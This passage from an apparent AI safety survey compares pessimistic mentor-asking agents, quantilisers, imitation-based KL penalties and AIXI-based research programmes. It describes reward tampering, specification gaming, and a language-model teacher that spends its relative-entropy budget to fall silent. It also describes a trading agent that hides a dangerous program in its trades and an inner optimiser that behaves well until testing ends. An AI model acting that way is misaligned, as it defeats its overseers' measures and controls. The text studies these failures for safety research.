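The cautious agent can still learn about the lever from its mentor. At each step it draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor, at random according to its beliefs. It asks for help if the mentor's reward in that world would exceed the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin. Suppose the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and the agent believes there is a 50% chance that the mentor would pull the lever. It then asks with probability $0.9 \times 0.5 \times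 0.2 = 0.09$. If the mentor leaves the lever alone, the agent learns that asking is less useful than it thought. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking goes to zero and that the agent's value approaches or exceeds the mentor's.

Their main safety result concerns unprecedented events. Let $E$ be any event that a program with suitable limits on time and memory can detect. With probability at least

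$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, although the mentor might. Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world $\mu$. The number $c_E$ compares that weight with the weight of an altered copy of $\mu$, which behaves identically until $E$ happens and then pays 0 forever.

No observation can separate the copy from the true world before $E$ happens, so if $\beta$ is high enough, the copy stays among the retained hypotheses. Causing $E$ is then worth 0 in the worst case, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. Many hypotheses like this copy keep the agent from doing things that nobody has done before, in almost the same way that the imaginary hell for disobedience in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior kept AIXI following a foolish policy.

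The guarantee covers the agent's whole life from its first step. It also offers some protection if the agent's goal is wrong. If nobody has ever tampered with the reward signal and the mentor never would, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never tamper with it, even if its designers couldn't define tampering. No other criterion in the theory of universal agents offers as much in both respects.

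The guarantee requires extreme caution. If the true world has a prior weight of $2^{-20}$ and the altered copy has $2^{-10}$ times that weight, a 99 per cent guarantee requires $1-\beta$ to be about $10^{-11}$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent learns which world it is in. If this raises the weight of the true world to 1/2, $1-\beta$ can be about $5 \times 10^{-6}$. The theorem also doesn't distinguish harmful novelties from useful ones. But the agent doesn't merely copy its mentor. If the mentor chooses by tossing a coin and heads gives twice the reward of tails, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

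Two further limitations are more serious. The agent is intractable except with very simple hypotheses. Its performance guarantee is relative to how well the mentor would do from the agent's present situation, so an agent already in a trap can still meet it. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for agents in general environments, apart from bounds on how well an agent predicts the results of its own policy.

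### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor proposed a simpler restraint, the quantiliser. The designer supplies a base distribution of actions, such as the actions people would take. The agent ranks these by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her guarantee that, for any unforeseen cost, the expected cost of a 0.1-quantiliser is at most 10 times that of the base distribution. This holds because no action becomes more than 10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

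Suppose one in 10,000 human plans for making money on the stock market would also crash it, and that these plans have the highest expected profit. A maximiser always chooses such a plan. A 0.1-quantiliser does so one time in 1,000, and a 0.01-quantiliser one time in 100.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, works out when this restraint is worth having. True performance is the designer's written score plus an unwritten part. Suppose the unwritten part is never positive and lowers the demonstrators' performance by at most $k$ on average. Then the quantiliser's average true performance is at least its average score minus $k/q$. For example, let the demonstrators' average score be 0.5 and $k$ be 0.02. Imitating them guarantees 0.48. If their best tenth of attempts average 0.9, a 0.1-quantiliser guarantees $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$. If their best hundredth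 average 0.95, a 0.01-quantiliser guarantees only $0.95 - 2 = -1.05$.

No strategy has a better guarantee under those conditions. But when the score can underrate an action by any amount and overrate it only by a limited amount, either pure imitation or pure optimisation has the best guarantee. When the error has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over. Ordinary learners exploited the score in all three tasks, and the quantilisers outperformed them. Quantilisation did substantially better than plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only at $q = 0.01$. It did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, which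 was the only task for which the guarantee held.

A quantiliser's bound applies immediately and to every possible hidden cost, so it passes both tests for a single decision. The bound weakens quickly when decisions repeat. An agent that separately picks from the top eighth at each of ten decisions can make a particular sequence of actions $8^{10}$ (about a billion) times as likely. The sequence can be dangerous even if each action looks harmless. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and runs the result as code. People make either trade about half the time, but a clever agent could choose a sequence of trades that encodes a dangerous program. The designer can avoid this by ranking whole policies instead of single actions, but then has to supply a trusted distribution over whole policies. *Embedded Agency*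 asks where trusted distributions would come from.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models learn the default distribution from people. They first train a base model to predict human text, then train it further for reward while penalising its relative entropy from the base model. Ortega and Braun studied this penalty for departing from a default policy.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why an imitator is a poor substitute for the people it imitates. In a situation it has never seen, a careful imitator can't rule out actions that people would never take. Suppose it assigns such an action a probability of 1/1,000. An agent that always takes that action has a relative entropy of only $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ from the imitator, but an infinite relative entropy from the people.

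Their theorem applies this to an ideal Bayesian imitator that uses Solomonoff's prior. For each hypothesis about the demonstrators, there is a slightly longer program that behaves identically until some simple unprecedented event and then maximises reward. The imitator has to give that program some weight, so after such an event an agent can follow an almost reward-maximising policy whose relative entropy to the imitator is little more than the length of the extra code. More training data barely helps, because although it makes simple unprecedented events rarer, the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

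Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in Mixtral, an openly available language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies and giving it a fixed relative-entropy budget for the whole conversation. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a budget of 20, the teacher used much of it early on to fall silent, after which staying silent added almost no relative entropy. With a budget of 10, it did this less reliably. A model that compared transcripts preferred those of the original model to those of the budget-20 teacher 89 per cent of the time, and to those of the budget-10 teacher 85 per cent.

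The researchers concede that the experiment doesn't test every step of their argument. Silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, whereas the theorem relies on reward-maximising policies being simple in themselves. The harm was also trivial. But the experiment confirms that a small total budget can produce a lasting change in behaviour, which a developer who looks only at the average penalty per token could miss.

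Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns to it. With high probability, an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the real demonstrators. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. Nobody has a practical way to compute such an imitator for a large model.

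Weaker versions of the idea have already been implemented. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies systems that generate several answers and keep the one a learned reward model scores highest. The reward model is accurate only for typical answers, so the method subtracts a penalty from the scores of unusual ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, predicts that limiting optimisation in general would reduce performance too much, because the limit would restrict good plans as much as bad ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that weaker optimisation doesn't repair an unreliable reward signal. Both are valid objections to uniform limits, but they apply less to a penalty aimed at cases where the reward model is probably wrong.

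### Which ideal to study

Researchers also disagree about which kind of ideal is worth studying. AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that announced its launch in 2026, models risks and remedies in variants of AIXI and aims to apply the results to real systems. Its founders drew heavily on Cohen's work on cautious agents. They believe that reinforcement learners that keep learning over long horizons converge on some version of AIXI as they become more powerful.

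They say that this claim needs to be made more rigorous, and that they are unsure of both the path and the accuracy of the convergence. Their open questions include how embedded agents should reason about themselves as they improve, and how limited computation affects the preference for simple hypotheses. They also ask how an ideal predictor should turn the universal prior into proper probabilities, and whether some other limit-computable predictor is better than Solomonoff's. These questions concern the main features of the supposed endpoint, so "some version of AIXI" could still mean many different agents. Wyeth, one of the founders, provisionally takes the more modest position that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to express the problem of aligning a superintelligence.

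The modest position is easier to defend. Standard reinforcement learning theory often assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake, which removes the lever problem, whereas AIXI's environments include traps. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth adds that AIXI visibly pursues only its reward signal, so it is hard to fool oneself into thinking it is friendly.

Neither point gives a guarantee by any particular date. Wyeth accepts that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems only asymptotically, if at all. He therefore hopes to transfer only guarantees that still hold despite constant factors, and expects the constants to be large enough to spoil any attempt to specify human values exactly. AIXI's definition takes the reward as given, so by design it does not address goals. The cautious variants do better on both tests, so the case for the programme depends more on them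 than on AIXI.

Demski and Garrabrant hold that dualistic ideals hide the failures that matter. AIXI never builds a successor that drops its goals, and its search for good plans never produces a separate optimiser with aims of its own, so testing a proposal on AIXI can't reveal either failure. *Embedded Agency* also warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what we care about once we optimise for it. In the adversarial form, another optimiser manipulates the measure. That optimiser may be part of the system itself, and it has no reason to act until testing is over, so good behaviour in tests of weaker systems would be little reassurance.

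Wyeth replies that some of these objections matter less for the current kind of AI progress. Self-improvement so far has meant faster software engineering more than programs proving theorems about their own successors, so the Löbian obstacle hasn't appeared in the expected form. Pretrained networks also look much like the opaque predictors that AIXI's theory describes. This is a reasonable account of present systems, but it doesn't answer the objection that some failures appear only at high levels of optimisation. Demski and Garrabrant treat the agent's goals as more central than AIXI does, but they offer no criterion that an agent could satisfy or violate by any date.

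A third approach, which Stuart Russell has pursued since his work on bounded optimality, is to prove things about the program that actually runs. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treat the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is the product of the payoffs. A chance of 0.999 per round leaves a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. They show that, in general, any algorithm either asks a mentor for help constantly or almost certainly causes a catastrophe. However, if an algorithm could learn the mentor's type of policy in a world without catastrophes, another can learn it in a dangerous world while asking for help less and less often.

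Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn reward. Their algorithm asks the mentor for help in situations unlike any it has seen and otherwise follows an ordinary learning method. It relies on the mentor's knowledge carrying over between similar situations. Unlike Cohen and Hutter, they compare the agent and the mentor from the same starting point, so the agent's regret includes losses from traps it fell into earlier. They prove that both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than time.

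This guarantee has an explicit but slow rate. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the regret over $T$ steps can grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, halving the average regret takes 16 times as many steps when $n = 1$ and about four million times as many when $n = 10$. Describing a camera image takes far more than ten numbers. The guarantee therefore covers finite times in principle, but it may be too weak to be useful within a robot's working life. Like AIXI's theory, the approach takes the reward as given. Its protection against a bad goal comes from the mentor's example.

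### What training produces

All these approaches assume that a capable system will be optimal, or nearly optimal, in some definable sense. Sceptics doubt that training produces such systems. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* discusses Alex Turner's objection that reward shapes a trained system's behaviour without becoming its goal.

Suppose developers train a system on thousands of levers, and every trap has a red handle. The system may learn to avoid red. It would then pull a green lever even if that lever had a 0.99 probability of being a trap. A Bayes-optimal agent with the right probabilities wouldn't pull it, and neither would a worst-case agent. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually try red levers, which the trained system avoids. The trained system therefore behaves like none of these three agents, even though it performed perfectly in training.

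A commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement makes a related objection. Designers can define a series of agents that converge on something like AIXI, but the commenter sees little reason to think that popular training methods produce such a series. Developers use reward to signal what they want. They usually give it over short episodes, through a channel that the system can't easily tamper with, to a model already trained on human text. AIXI solves a different problem, in which the reward doesn't have to convey anything. On this view, a better model is an assistance game, in which the agent tries to satisfy a person whose preferences it has to work out. The commenter would be more impressed by a series of agents that get steadily better at such games until one stops responding to the person's signals.

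Wyeth answers that developers want systems to keep learning while they work on longer tasks, and will update them on reward many times along the way. Such a system would have a strong incentive to seek reward across a very wide range of tasks, and if it generalises well, it should generalise toward something like AIXI. He also asks why a change of circumstances would break the system's goal without breaking its abilities. One possible answer is that competence can survive a change that makes the goal wrong, as it does in the system that avoids red but still operates levers perfectly well. Wyeth's argument is stronger if training is varied enough to expose every such shortcut, but developers can't easily check that. He still worries to some degree that a system might behave differently once its training stops. He suspects that his confusion about this has to do with embedded agency, but he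 isn't confident that this is the right frame.

Experiments with current systems give each side some support. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models achieve high observed reward while doing worse on hidden safety objectives, even without training on the tasks. This fits the AIXI picture of a system that pursues the reward it can see. But the paper attributes the failures to poor exploration. The models are competent from the start, settle on a locally rewarding strategy, and never discover the safe one. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task. An asymptotically optimal agent would have kept exploring, and a pessimistic one would have asked for help, so neither ideal describes these models. The closest parallel is the good enough effect, in which AIXI stops exploring because it has calculated that further exploration isn't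 worthwhile, but these results don't show that the models make any such calculation.
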